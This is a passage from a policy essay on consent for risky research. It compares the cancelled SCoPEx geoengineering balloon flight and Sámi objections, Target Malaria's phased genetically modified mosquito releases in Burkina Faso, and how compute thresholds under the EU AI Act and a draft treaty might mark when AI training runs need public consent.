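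Accounts differ on who made the decision to cancel. Fountain and Flavelle (2021) reported in the *New York Times* that the company said it had, in agreement with the Harvard committee. SRM360 and the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse (2023), in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, attribute the cancellation to the Swedish government. In every version somebody other than the Sámi decided, so the council had considerable influence over the outcome but no recognised right to refuse. Keith later said that in a public battle of Harvard against Indigenous peoples, "we can't proceed", and Oksanen compares this to the veto that Indigenous peoples have sought for decades, without success, over mines and other extractive projects.

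The Harvard Crimson reported that the committee promised a "listening-based engagement activity" in Sweden. The research team supported the delay. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its existence, wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the engagement never took place. The team had suspended work by August 2023, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harvard continues to study solar geoengineering under a separate research programme.

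### Two objections in one letter

The February letter makes two objections that call for different remedies, and one concerns the flight. The signatories found it "remarkable" that the project had reached an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without, as they understood it, applying for permits or talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Sámi. They also pointed out that the advisory committee had no Swedish member and that almost all its members were US citizens or residents.

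A request in February 2021 would still have counted as "prior" on a plain reading of FAO's definition, because nobody had yet authorised the flight. Under the Expert Mechanism's stricter test, the request would probably have been due before the agreement to use Esrange.

It is less clear that FPIC applied. The letter does not mention FPIC or the UN declaration. Campaigners argued on the Sámi's behalf that FPIC applied, for example in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, and Oksanen agrees that article 32 required the team to seek consent. But article 32 covers projects that affect Indigenous lands or territories, and a balloon that tests its own steering hardly affects the land below it. Oksanen also suspects that the team kept quiet in the hope that the Sámi would not notice, and points to the committee's stated commitment to consult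 Indigenous leaders. However, according to Oksanen's footnote, the committee probably added that wording in response to the council's letter. The team may simply not have thought that a test flight needed anyone's consent.

The signatories also objected to the technology itself. They warned of "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if a country began injecting particles and then suddenly stopped, and feared that the prospect of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They saw "no acceptable reasons" for allowing SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else, and said that nobody should advance the technology without "full, global consensus". In June the council repeated the demand to Harvard in *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), which more than 30 Indigenous organisations signed.

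Earlier consultation would have met the first objection but probably not the second. Larsson Blind said the council had reacted "quite instinctively" because solar geoengineering conflicts with the Sámi view that people should adapt to nature. If the team had asked a year sooner, the council would most likely have refused sooner. According to Risse, the team contacted the council after the letter arrived but did not find it responsive.

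The council conceded that the experiment might do little or no environmental harm, but its petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, objected to the tests as a first step towards legitimising the technology. The signatories of the February letter had likewise insisted that the committee treat the flight as "integral" to SCoPEx's overall goal. They had grounds for this, because the team's stated purpose was to prepare for a release of particles later that year, possibly also from Kiruna. An earlier letter from campaign groups, published by Geoengineering Monitor (2021), had pointed this out.

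The SCoPEx team had already resisted this argument. Commenting on the committee's draft plan for public engagement, it said that no single research project should have to answer questions such as whether deployment would be ethical, or whether research is a slippery slope towards it. The team has a point, since a plume experiment is a poor place to settle how the world's climate should be governed. But if every project can give the same answer, the wider questions never come up for a decision during the research stage. FPIC guidance supports the council at least on disclosure, since it requires that people asked about one phase be told the project's entire scope.

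A people's authority over its own territory does not extend easily to a worldwide research agenda. Risse thinks Harvard should have told the council that it respectfully disagreed, and found another place to fly. Moving would respect the Sámi's refusal over their own land but leave the second objection unanswered, and SCoPEx had already moved once, from Arizona to Sweden, according to Goldtooth. But the council's standard of full global consensus would let any dissenting group stop the research for everyone, including people in hot, poor countries who may want to know whether the technology could help them. Oksanen suggests that the council may have "overplayed their hand" by demanding so much that others could exclude it from later discussions.

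Legal scholar Aaron Cooper (2021), in *Sámi Council resistance to SCoPEX highlights the complex questions surrounding geoengineering*, offers two ways to read FPIC for a matter of global concern. It could mean consultation, which he thinks easily becomes a formality, or it could transfer part of the power to decide. The second is closer to what the council wanted, but Cooper does not say how to weigh one people's refusal against another's acceptance. The demand for "strong public buy-in" before anyone develops superintelligence leaves the same question open.

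### Consent in Australia and Canada

Other geoengineering researchers have asked for consent before experimenting. Australian university researchers tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef, spraying fine droplets of seawater into the air to make clouds reflect more sunlight and so protect the coral. According to Oksanen, they obtained the consent of the Manduburra organisation, which represents the traditional owners of the local land and water, and one of its members observed the experiment. The Manduburra representative welcomed a technique that might prevent coral bleaching and "relies on natural processes".

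Physical effect on the environment does not explain why the Australian experiment went ahead and the Harvard one had to stop, since the Australian team sprayed something into the air and the Harvard team would have released nothing. Oksanen emphasises the consultation, which probably mattered, but the Manduburra also stood to gain from a healthier reef and did not regard the method as an assault on nature. The Sámi had no comparable local benefit to weigh. Manduburra consent also did not satisfy opponents elsewhere. The ETC Group condemned the Australian experiment as risky and did not mention in its report that the traditional owners had agreed to it.

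An entrepreneur's project put iron into the sea off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia, to stimulate the growth of plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide. One of the islands' two Haida band councils consented, but the other did not approve the project. Many Haida people thought that the approving council had acted against the majority's wishes and that the project's backers had acted in bad faith. The promoters had obtained a form of consent beforehand, and the community still disputed it. Oksanen thinks the episode probably made Indigenous peoples more sceptical of geoengineering research in general.

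### Why object so early?

Oksanen, drawing on 2016 studies by Lawrence and Kløcker and by Lindahl and colleagues, writes that Indigenous peoples have learned that they can often stop a project only at an early stage. Where strong economic interests are at stake, "consultation" has often meant hearing what others have already decided. Developers then defend a project, or its expansion, by pointing to what they have already spent. So Indigenous peoples tend to refuse a project before work begins if they have doubts about it.

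Early spending on a project can weaken a later objection even if decision-makers ignore sunk costs (money already spent and unrecoverable), as economists usually say they should. Suppose a mine would cost 100 to build, earn 120, and do harm worth 50 to the people nearby. A fair official who counted the harm would reject it at the outset, because 120 − 100 − 50 = −30. Once the company has spent 60, finishing costs only another 40, and the same official would approve it, because 120 − 40 − 50 = 30. The community would therefore lose the argument by waiting to object, even though the harm is the same.

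Cooper cites the Storheia wind farm in Norway, which went ahead despite objections and its effects on reindeer husbandry. By contrast, the council objected to SCoPEx before the first flight, when cancelling cost the Swedish company little and the researchers could still use the gondola for other purposes.

A community that refuses early when in doubt will also turn down some projects it would have accepted with better information. FAO's provision for revisiting a decision reduces this drawback. The council's position left less room for revisiting because it rejected the technology itself.

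### Whether research must come first

Many researchers think that early refusals defeat the purpose of informed consent. Nobody can sensibly accept or refuse a plan to cool the planet without knowing what it would do, and these researchers argue that some of this knowledge has to come from experiments. MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024) says that scientists need outdoor tests to narrow the uncertainties and that there is "really no way around that". On this view, a veto on research deprives people of the information they would later need to consent, or to refuse with good reason.

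Small experiments supply only part of that information. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) describes their main role as improving components of climate models and identifying further uncertainties. SCoPEx would have helped modellers represent a plume of particles. A reindeer herder who wanted to know how years of injections would change the snow on winter pastures would have learned very little from it directly, and no balloon flight could have shown who would control the technology or whether governments would use it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Supporters of outdoor research are still working out how large a useful experiment has to be. *We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Here's how*, an opinion piece by geoengineering researchers on e-mc2.gr, describes a British-funded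 project to find the minimum scale at which a test would meaningfully reduce the key uncertainties.

The argument also does not separate the decision to do the research from the decision to eventually use it. People may well need experimental results to judge deployment, but they could have judged the Kiruna flight without any, because the team could have explained in 2020 the equipment, the planned release of particles and the purpose of both. The need for research is therefore a reason not to ban experiments everywhere, but it does not excuse failing to ask the people who live where the experiment will take place.

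Opponents reply that research not only informs a later choice but also trains specialists, attracts money and makes an extreme idea seem normal, until there is a constituency that wants to use the technology. Naomi Klein, the writer and activist, pointed to Keith's carbon-capture company, which had early backing from Bill Gates and from an investor in Alberta's oil sands. That is a reason to examine Keith's interests, but the company removes carbon from the air and does not sell solar geoengineering. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of the field's governance, provides better evidence. It describes an "explosion" of new philanthropic funding in the past few years, and its timeline includes two commercial ventures, Make Sunsets and Stardust Solutions. A constituency does seem to be forming, although worsening climate change could explain this just as well as momentum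 from research could.

Outdoor experiments have shown little momentum. The British project SPICE planned to spray a small amount of water from a hose attached to a balloon, but its leader cancelled the test amid concerns about a patent and public engagement. SCoPEx was later cancelled too. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected a cloud-brightening test that had already begun on a former aircraft carrier. One person at the meeting complained that the organisers had avoided public scrutiny "until they had already operationalized their scheme" (Undark, *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?*, 2024). Opponents could fairly answer that these projects were easy to stop because people objected while the projects were still small.

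Risse compares a future in which scientists stop this research with one in which they continue. In both, fossil fuel interests slow emissions cuts. Without the research, nobody has a way to relieve the worst warming quickly, and with it, governments use the technology to delay cuts further. Risse concludes that neither choice determines the outcome, and supports research on the condition that its advocates also work to prevent its misuse. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they count against assuming that a research veto is automatically the cautious choice.

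Better evidence supports a different worry, that early objections encourage secrecy. Bedsworth reports with dismay that one of SCoPEx's lead investigators concluded that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes strong resistance to experiments the public can see, while similar work advances in less visible settings. A consent rule that relies on researchers to announce their plans voluntarily would punish those who do.

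Members of the advisory committee want oversight to start sooner and to apply to everyone. Harvard created the committee several years after SCoPEx began, at least as a concept, so the committee could not influence the early choices, and outsiders accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that standardised or centralised oversight, in place from the outset, can reduce such tensions. Sikina Jinnah told UC Santa Cruz that researchers should begin by explaining the idea and seeking initial reactions, then work more closely with affected communities as an outdoor experiment approaches. These steps resemble FAO's phases, but with engagement in place of consent.

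### The same dispute over AI research

None of these sources applies the SCoPEx dispute to AI, so what follows is inference. The Kiruna flight, like mineral exploration, resembles a small training run that prepares for a large one. A rule based only on each run's direct effects would never require consent for the small one.

Theoretical AI work is closer to the computer modelling that geoengineering researchers did for years before proposing any flight. Some campaigners oppose all geoengineering research, but the Saami Council concentrated on field tests and technology development. Requiring consent for AI theory would be harder still, because a mathematical result about how models learn may be equally useful for medicine, translation and superintelligence, and its author may have none of them in mind. Even so, a draft treaty discussed below would ban some AI research.

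Esrange had launched hundreds of balloons before this one, and Harvard expected to reuse the SCoPEx platform for atmospheric research unrelated to geoengineering, but the council objected to this flight because of the purpose of the programme behind it. In AI development, a stated aim of building superintelligence corresponds to that programme. By the same reasoning, a small training run might need no one's agreement when a hospital wants a better scanner, but might be part of a project that does need agreement when a company has announced that it is working towards superintelligence. Consent would then be needed when the company adopts that aim and begins to fund it, well before any particular run.

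This would deal with the problem of judging each step in isolation, but companies could avoid the rule by describing their aims more vaguely. The SCoPEx investigator's remark suggests that some would. A funder could make evasion harder by withholding money until a project passes a review. For SPICE, the British research councils made funding for the outdoor test conditional on the team meeting five criteria, which included considering future uses of the technology and engaging the public. An independent panel advised on whether the team had met them. Its members were academics and one representative of a campaign group, so it could check the researchers but not give the public's consent. If a company pays for its own research, some outside body would need to impose such a condition.

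The case for doing research first is in one way stronger for AI. Researchers can train a small model and observe its behaviour directly, whereas releasing a kilogram of chalk dust would reveal little about the effects of cooling the planet. For the most capable systems, though, the experiment and the product are nearly the same thing. SCoPEx could have produced its data without cooling anything, and anyone who wanted to use the method would still have needed a fleet of aircraft or balloons. When a company trains a frontier model to find out what it can do, it ends up with a model it can use. People who agreed to the training run only to learn more would need a separate agreement about what happens to the model afterwards.

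Opponents of early AI research can also argue that AI has many more supporters than geoengineering does. Risse notes that geoengineering research lacks broad support on either the left or the right, and that most politicians avoid the subject. AI companies have customers, investors and costly data centres, so a late refusal would meet far more resistance than the Saami Council's did.

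## Target Malaria: agreement sought for each phase of a stepwise programme

The SCoPEx team's flight was cancelled before the team had held any public engagement in Sweden. Target Malaria, a research consortium that aims to fight malaria with genetically modified mosquitoes, spent years seeking agreement from villagers in Burkina Faso, and asked again before it released a new kind of mosquito. The government still ended the project there in August 2025, eleven days after a release that the village, two state agencies and an ethics committee had approved.

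The consortium eventually wants to use a gene drive, a genetic element that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of about half, as is normal. Over generations it can spread through a whole population, even if it makes the animals less able to breed. The modified insects would go on breeding and crossing borders without further human help, and it might be impossible to remove the gene from the wild. *Reinventing malaria control*, a 2026 review, warns that the effects on other species and ecosystems could be substantial and irreversible.

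### Three kinds of mosquito

Imperial College London leads Target Malaria, with core funding from the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its partner in Burkina Faso from 2012 was the Institut de Recherche en Sciences de la Santé (IRSS), a public research institute. The country had an estimated 8.1 million malaria cases and more than 16,000 deaths in 2023, according to Target Malaria. The researchers hope to shrink the population of malaria-carrying mosquitoes enough to stop transmission. They planned three phases, the first two intended to train staff, gather data and give regulators and villagers some experience before anyone released gene-drive mosquitoes.

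| Phase | What the mosquitoes do | How long the modification lasts | Whose agreement the project obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile males, Bana, 2019 | Males mate but have no offspring | One generation | Neighbours of the laboratory, then the village |
| Male bias, Souroukoudingan, 2025 | Fertile; males father mostly sons | Probably less than two wet seasons | Neighbours of the laboratory, then the village |
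| Gene drive, no date set | Pass the modification to nearly all offspring | Indefinitely, by design | Nobody's yet |

### Bana: four signatures for a village

The project first needed agreement in the city of Bobo-Dioulasso, where IRSS has its insectary, a secure laboratory for breeding insects. In 2016 the project wanted to import eggs of the sterile-male strain. Scientific American's *A Revolutionary Genetic Experiment is Planned for a West African Village* reported in 2017 that no law gave the neighbours a say, but the project had made their consent a condition. A teacher who lived across the street feared that the scientists were breeding mosquitoes to release on local people, but she changed her mind after touring the building and signed.

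*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021), an account by members of the project, reports that the National Biosafety Agency issued its import permit before the neighbours formally signed their consent. The mosquito eggs arrived after both the permit and the signing. By FAO's definition of "prior", the consent came too late for the authorisation but in time for the start of work.

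For the release, the team chose Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds. Researchers first studied how the village made decisions, through 35 interviews and 15 group discussions. With the villagers, they worked out a procedure in which representatives would sign for everyone. They consulted women, young people and ethnic minorities about the proposed representatives, then put the list to a meeting of the whole village. In September 2017 three auditors, one of them from outside the project, assessed whether people knew enough to decide. The team acted on the auditors' recommendations before asking for a decision. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed.

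That signature covered the release. Households decided separately whether to let researchers into their homes to collect mosquitoes. Nobody could opt out of the release, because a family cannot keep modified mosquitoes away from its compound. Pare Toe and colleagues write that no villager raised this point, and that the group's decision seemed to take precedence over individual ones.

The biosafety agency also held its own consultation and told the project not to take part. The agency heard 66 people in Bana and 122 in Souroukoudingan, a second village involved in the study, and up to 97.3% of them favoured the release, according to Kabore-Zoungrana's *Consulting affected communities as part of the regulatory process*. The agency authorised the release in August 2018.

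About four months before the release, the project surveyed Bana's households again and asked the representatives to confirm their approval. Of those surveyed, 96% agreed with the research, but only 56% could describe the plan to release sterile males. (The counts printed beside that figure, 76 of 126, give 60%.) So a sizeable minority agreed to a plan they could not describe, although they knew the mosquitoes were genetically modified. The project treated the survey as confirmation of the village's decision, but the survey is good evidence only that people were willing, and is weaker evidence that they were informed.

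On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes and about 8,500 unmodified siblings to learn how long they lived and how far they flew. The team did not expect the release to reduce malaria.

### What the villagers heard about gene drives

In early 2017, two years before the release, outreach workers were using picture cards to explain DNA to villagers but had not yet mentioned gene drives. Delphine Thizy, who directed the project's engagement work, told Scientific American that the team did not want people to expect a miracle cure, that field trials were years away, and that gene drives are hard for people anywhere to understand.

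These are fair reasons for not starting with the most difficult subject, but the sterile males had little purpose without the later phases. Thizy described their release as preparing scientists and residents for the eventual arrival of gene-drive mosquitoes. The form signed in 2018 included the project's context and its steps. Pare Toe and colleagues list what the project wanted villagers to understand before deciding. The list includes what the mosquitoes were, how the release and monitoring would work, and that this was not the final technology, but not what the final technology would do.

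Target Malaria later adopted a stricter standard, closer to what FPIC guidance requires. Its *Our community agreement model* (2023) commits the project to telling communities about its "ultimate research objectives" as well as its current activities.

### Souroukoudingan: a new procedure for a fertile mosquito

The second strain carries a gene for an enzyme that breaks the X chromosome in most of a male's sperm, so about 95% of his offspring in the laboratory were male. Male mosquitoes do not bite. Both sexes are fertile, but only half their offspring inherit the modification, which also somewhat reduces fertility and survival. Target Malaria's *Non gene drive genetically modified male bias mosquitoes* (2023) predicted that the modification would fade from a wild population, probably within two wet seasons. IRSS imported the strain in March 2022, after the regulator and the insectary's neighbours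 approved, and studied it indoors for three years.

Meanwhile the project rewrote its agreement procedure. *Procedural legitimacy* (Sykes, Bigirwenkya and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside observers had questioned whether a few signatories could legitimately decide for Bana, and that the team doubted it could repeat five years of preparation in every new village. The project consulted engagement specialists, ethicists and entomologists, giving priority to Africans.

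*Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports that the experts rejected the term FPIC because the project was not working in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples, and because they wanted a term that would suit everyone with a stake in the research. They chose "community agreement", meaning permission for research to proceed on negotiated terms, with the informed approval of all relevant stakeholders. The project still promised that no activity would go ahead without a community's agreement, which makes the choice of term less important than it may seem. But the project made this promise voluntarily, and villagers had no legal right to back it up.

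Under the 2023 procedure, villages where a release would take place decide on the release. Surrounding villages, where researchers would only trap mosquitoes, receive information and agree only to the trapping. This is reasonable for an insect that should die out near the release site, but much less so for one designed to spread.

In July 2025 the biosafety agency and the environmental assessment agency approved the release within four days of each other. The national health ethics committee also approved it, and the project obtained the agreement of the villages where it would work. IRSS's *Release of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2025) adds that research participants gave individual consent. On 11 August the team released the mosquitoes at Souroukoudingan in front of officials, religious and customary leaders, civil society groups and people from nearby villages.

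Sources disagree on how many mosquitoes there were. Kupferschmidt's *Science* report *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (2025) and ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025) both give about 16,000. West Africa Weekly's *Burkina Faso Bans Gates-Backed GM Mosquito Experiments, Samples To Be Destroyed Nationwide* gives 75,000, but it also calls the mosquitoes sterile, which was true only of the 2019 strain. The lower figure is therefore more credible, though IRSS did not publish a number in its announcement.

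### Permission withdrawn within a week

On 18 August the authorities ordered IRSS to suspend all its work for Target Malaria. Kupferschmidt reported that judicial police searched the institute, and that staff later complained that officers had treated them "like criminals" and searched their vehicles for mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had terminated the project nationwide. IRSS killed the mosquitoes left in the insectary, and the government sent a team to spray Souroukoudingan with insecticide.

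The ministry's announcement gave no reasons, according to Seneweb. According to a summary of Kupferschmidt's article, a disinformation campaign preceded the raid, and the government cited a lack of public support. The ministry was overruling the biosafety agency, which works under its technical supervision and had authorised the release six weeks earlier.

The termination is not an example of a community changing its mind, because the government withdrew permission, not the village of Souroukoudingan, which had agreed to the release. The project's own rules required the village's agreement for the release, but that agreement gave the village no power to keep the research going. A national government has good grounds for claiming the final say over an organism that could eventually spread across the country.

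### Claims of intimidation and false promises

The Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities (2025), an alliance of Burkinabe groups, welcomed the decision as wise and historic. The African Centre for Biodiversity circulated the coalition's statement and, in its own introduction, accused the project of using "intimidation and fear" to obtain consent, dividing communities with false promises and silencing people.

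Target Malaria did not answer these accusations in its response to the termination. It said that it respected the ministry's decision, had complied with national law for 13 years and had built a dialogue based on trust with local communities.

The centre gave no dates, names or incidents in that introduction, so the charge of intimidation is hard to assess. Some evidence from the first phase counts against it. The women, young people and members of ethnic minorities whom the auditors interviewed in Bana supported the representatives chosen to speak for them, and the regulator found overwhelming support with no project staff present. But project members ran most of the audit, villagers may not speak freely to officials, and none of this evidence covers the 2025 release. The auditors also found gaps in the project's analysis of power relations.

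Villagers could have formed false hopes without anyone making a false promise. To count mosquitoes, researchers sprayed insecticide in people's bedrooms and collected the dead insects. Scientific American reported that one elder in Bana thanked God that malaria had declined since the work began, "because mosquitoes don't bite us anymore". The project told villagers that the release itself would bring no health benefit, and the 2018 form had a section on benefits. Even so, a village may welcome researchers for reasons that have little to do with the planned experiment.

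The project also made its evidence hard for outsiders to check. Inf'OGM, a French news service on genetically modified organisms, asked to see the signed consent forms but did not get them. Target Malaria replied that the forms belonged to IRSS and that the signatories would have to agree before a media outlet could publish them. Withholding the forms protects the villagers' privacy, but the project could have asked them for permission. Pare Toe and colleagues concede that neither the ethics committee nor the regulator reported its findings publicly before the release.

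### Consent to a phase and consent to a programme

Phased consent let the project learn from one release before it proposed another. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* (Yao, Millogo and colleagues, 2022) found that the modified males released at Bana were less fit than unmodified ones and travelled less far. Souroukoudingan could therefore decide using field data that Bana had lacked. But the released insects left no descendants, so the data could not show how a modification spreads from parent to offspring. The male-bias release would have supplied some of that evidence if the government had let it run.

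Asking at each phase also limits the consequences of a mistake. The authorities stopped the 2025 trial after a week by sealing one building and spraying one village, and if they had missed some insects, the modification would probably have died out. After a gene-drive release, the same measures might fail because the insects' descendants could already be breeding elsewhere. The experts whom Thizy convened said that communities would have repeated opportunities to change or end an agreement. After a gene-drive release, a village could still end its agreement to the research and send the scientists away, but the mosquitoes would remain, so the decision before the release is the last one that can fully protect a community.

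The drawback is that people may treat agreement to a harmless first phase as agreement to everything that follows. Bana accepted 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes, and its representatives signed a description of that study, but they did not agree to a gene drive. The project had chosen gene drives as its ultimate aim before it asked any village, and each successful phase gave it trained staff, a record of official approvals and a reason to continue. A village would be free to refuse the third phase, but doing so would mean rejecting what the project had worked towards for more than a decade.

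Opponents made the same connection. Ali Tapsoba of the monitoring coalition criticised the Souroukoudingan release because the project intended to use gene drives later, APA News reported. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, complain that critics conflate small trials with large-scale deployment, although the risks are very different. They write as developers who want to begin field trials, but they are right about the risks, since a male-bias mosquito that disappears within two years is no more dangerous if its developers plan to use gene drives later.

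People can reasonably refuse to help with a safe step towards something they oppose, as the Saami Council did. The sensible rule is to tell them about the whole programme at the first phase and record in writing that their answer covers only that phase. Target Malaria came close to this in 2023. For Bana, it recorded the limit on people's answer better than it explained the whole programme.

### A village cannot answer for a region

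Bana had 759 inhabitants when researchers counted them in 2014, while Burkina Faso now has more than 23 million. Moloo (2018), a critic of the project, argued that the consent of "only a handful of local residents" was not good enough for such a controversial technology. This seems overstated as an objection to the 2019 release of sterile males, which could hardly affect anyone beyond the village, but it would be a strong objection to releasing a gene drive, which could spread much further.

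The project does not yet have a procedure for seeking agreement to gene-drive releases. It had hoped to write one and test it with the male-bias strain, but gave up that plan because too much was unknown, including the design of the trial and the rules for mosquitoes that cross borders. Sykes and colleagues leave open whether communities in neighbouring countries would have to agree, and look to the African Union, the World Health Organization and regional blocs for guidance. Participants in the 2021 workshop had no solution for a trial area whose communities disagree. They called the question important but not urgent, since trials on that scale were unlikely in the medium term.

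If the project can never obtain valid regional consent, people in Bana and Souroukoudingan should have known this when they decided whether to help, because the phases they hosted might lead nowhere. International rules offer little guidance. A 2018 decision under the UN biodiversity convention provides for seeking the consent of affected Indigenous peoples, but Thizy, Coche and de Vries (2020) pointed out in *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* that existing guidelines give no clear procedure for other communities.

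Requiring every community's agreement would also have drawbacks. Malaria killed an estimated 597,000 people in 2023, nearly all in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test*. If one village could block a gene drive for the whole region, families elsewhere would lose a possible protection without a say. Leaving the decision to elected governments or a regional body would spread the power more fairly, but it would also let them override the village where the release takes place. One solution is to let the host village refuse to be the site and have a wider body decide whether anyone may release the insects at all.

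One country's refusal can affect work in other countries. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reported that the halt in Burkina Faso disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes.

### Successive AI models as phases

AI companies also work in steps, and often argue that releasing each model helps society prepare for the next. Target Malaria suggests two tests for this approach, which are whether the public learned something useful about the next model from a release, and whether anyone asked the public before the company went ahead. This comparison is an inference, and nobody involved in the project made it.

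OpenAI came closest to a phased release with GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. Citing fears of misuse, it published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August, and watched for harm in between. It published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People could learn something about each version from the previous one, but OpenAI had already trained the largest version before it published the smallest, so the public could learn only about the consequences of release. Experience with GPT-2 was also a poor guide to GPT-3 in 2020, which had more than 100 times as many parameters and could perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples.

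The public learned far more from ChatGPT, but too late to affect the training of GPT-4. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. What people learned that winter could still have influenced the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

A better example is o1-preview, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. OpenAI published graphs showing that performance rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer. Anyone who read them could expect a stronger model of the same kind, and OpenAI announced one, o3, that December. Three months would have been a short time for a public decision, but the information was already public.

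OpenAI did not ask the public to agree to the training of any of these models. It had outside specialists test some of them, which is more like the mosquito project's consultations with experts than its agreements with villages. Many people's choice to use ChatGPT is weaker evidence of consent than Bana's signatures, because users decided only for themselves and were not asked about the next model.

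A phased rule for AI would need a gap between model generations. Target Malaria finished its sterile-male work in 2021, imported the next strain in 2022 and released it in 2025. An AI developer would similarly have to publish what it had learned from one model, say what it expected of the next and what it was ultimately trying to build, and then wait for an answer before starting the main training run. Companies that overlap their projects leave no time for these steps.

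The early phases of AI development would also be less reliably harmless. Target Malaria built its first two strains to disappear, whereas a published AI model stays in circulation. The project could also identify the phase that would bring lasting change, because its scientists would have to add the gene drive. An AI developer may discover an important new ability only after training, so people who agreed to a modest next step could turn out to have agreed to a much larger one. They would then need a right to decide again before the company used or released the model.

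## Training runs: notice under the EU AI Act and approval under a draft treaty

Target Malaria could ask a village before each release because everyone could tell when a release was about to happen. The closest equivalent in AI development is a large training run, which lawmakers have begun to identify by the number of operations it uses. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify a regulator of the largest runs. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, would require approval for medium-sized runs and ban larger ones. The public would not decide on a run under either system, but together they allow a fairly direct test of whether a compute threshold could mark when to ask for consent.

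### Notice to the European Commission

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model is presumed capable enough to belong to this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

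The developer must then notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second condition can make notice due much earlier. According to recital 112, part of the Act's preamble, companies can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, because they plan large runs and set aside computing power for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) moves the date earlier still, by asking developers to estimate the total computation before the large pretraining run starts and to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

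The EU notice can come before the main run, as the FPIC starting rule would require, but in most other respects it is very different from consent. It needs to include little more than the estimated FLOP, to two significant figures, and how the company calculated it. The company can start training without waiting for a reply. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission disagrees, it confirms the classification and the run continues.

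Only the company and the Commission take part in this process. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so the public can find out that a model exists. But article 52 sets no date for listing a model and provides no period for comment. This falls short of consultation, which would at least require someone to hear those affected.

Elected politicians passed the Act, so a defender could argue that they agreed on the public's behalf to let companies train large models on these terms. Representative government normally works this way. But by FPIC standards, this is a general agreement given before anyone could describe the models, and the Expert Mechanism considers general statements of consent inadequate when they ignore a project's phases or full scope.

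The Act also has a weak counterpart to the renewal rule. The European Commission dates a model's "lifecycle" from the start of the large pretraining run and treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model, so post-training does not require a new notice. Small experimental runs fall outside the lifecycle. Companies must keep assessing risks throughout, including before key decisions, but they make those assessments themselves. One provision does resemble FPIC's material change. If the Commission has accepted that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

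The duties also leave a gap for models that a company never sells, because they fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that trained a model in the United States purely to help its own researchers could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

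### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a company to take a model off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) notes that the Commission adopted procedural rules for evaluating models two weeks before these powers took effect. Officials can therefore investigate and correct a developer, but the notice a developer gives is still not an application for permission.

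The AI Office has started to use its enforcement powers. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its capacity is modest, however. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and an online tool for individuals to report alleged breaches. Someone who objects to a lawful training run would have no breach to report.

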